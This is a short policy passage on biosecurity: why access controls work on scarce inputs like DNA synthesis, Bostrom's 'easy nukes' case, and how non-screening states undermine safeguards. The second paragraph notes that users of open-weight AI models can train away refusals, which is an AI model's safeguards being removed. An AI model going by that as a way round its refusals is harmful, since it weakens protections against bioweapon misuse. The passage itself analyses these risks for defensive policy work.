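Access checks work only when an attacker needs something scarce. DNA companies, registered laboratories and advanced chips are few enough to monitor. In Bostrom's hypothetical "easy nukes" case, nuclear weapons can be made from glass, metal and electricity, which are too common to monitor, so surveillance of people is almost the only way to prevent attacks. Biological weapons could become similarly hard to control if benchtop DNA synthesizers became cheap and common, or if people learned to make dangerous pathogens from ordinary supplies. Even then, vaccines and cleaner air would help protect people against a virus.

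Openly available AI models remove another check, because anyone can run them on their own computer, where no company sees the requests. Users can also often train away a model's refusals. Developers can remove dangerous biological data before training or decline to release their most capable models, but they cannot recall a copy once people have it. DNA screening matters more when such models are available, because a person with good instructions still needs materials.

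States that do not take part may be the hardest problem. One country with no screening could supply customers everywhere, and a government with a secret weapons programme can exempt its own laboratories. Trade rules may persuade foreign companies to screen, but they have little effect on a hostile state. Universal surveillance would face the same difficulty, because a government that refuses to screen DNA orders is unlikely to let outsiders check that it is watching all its citizens, including its weapons scientists.
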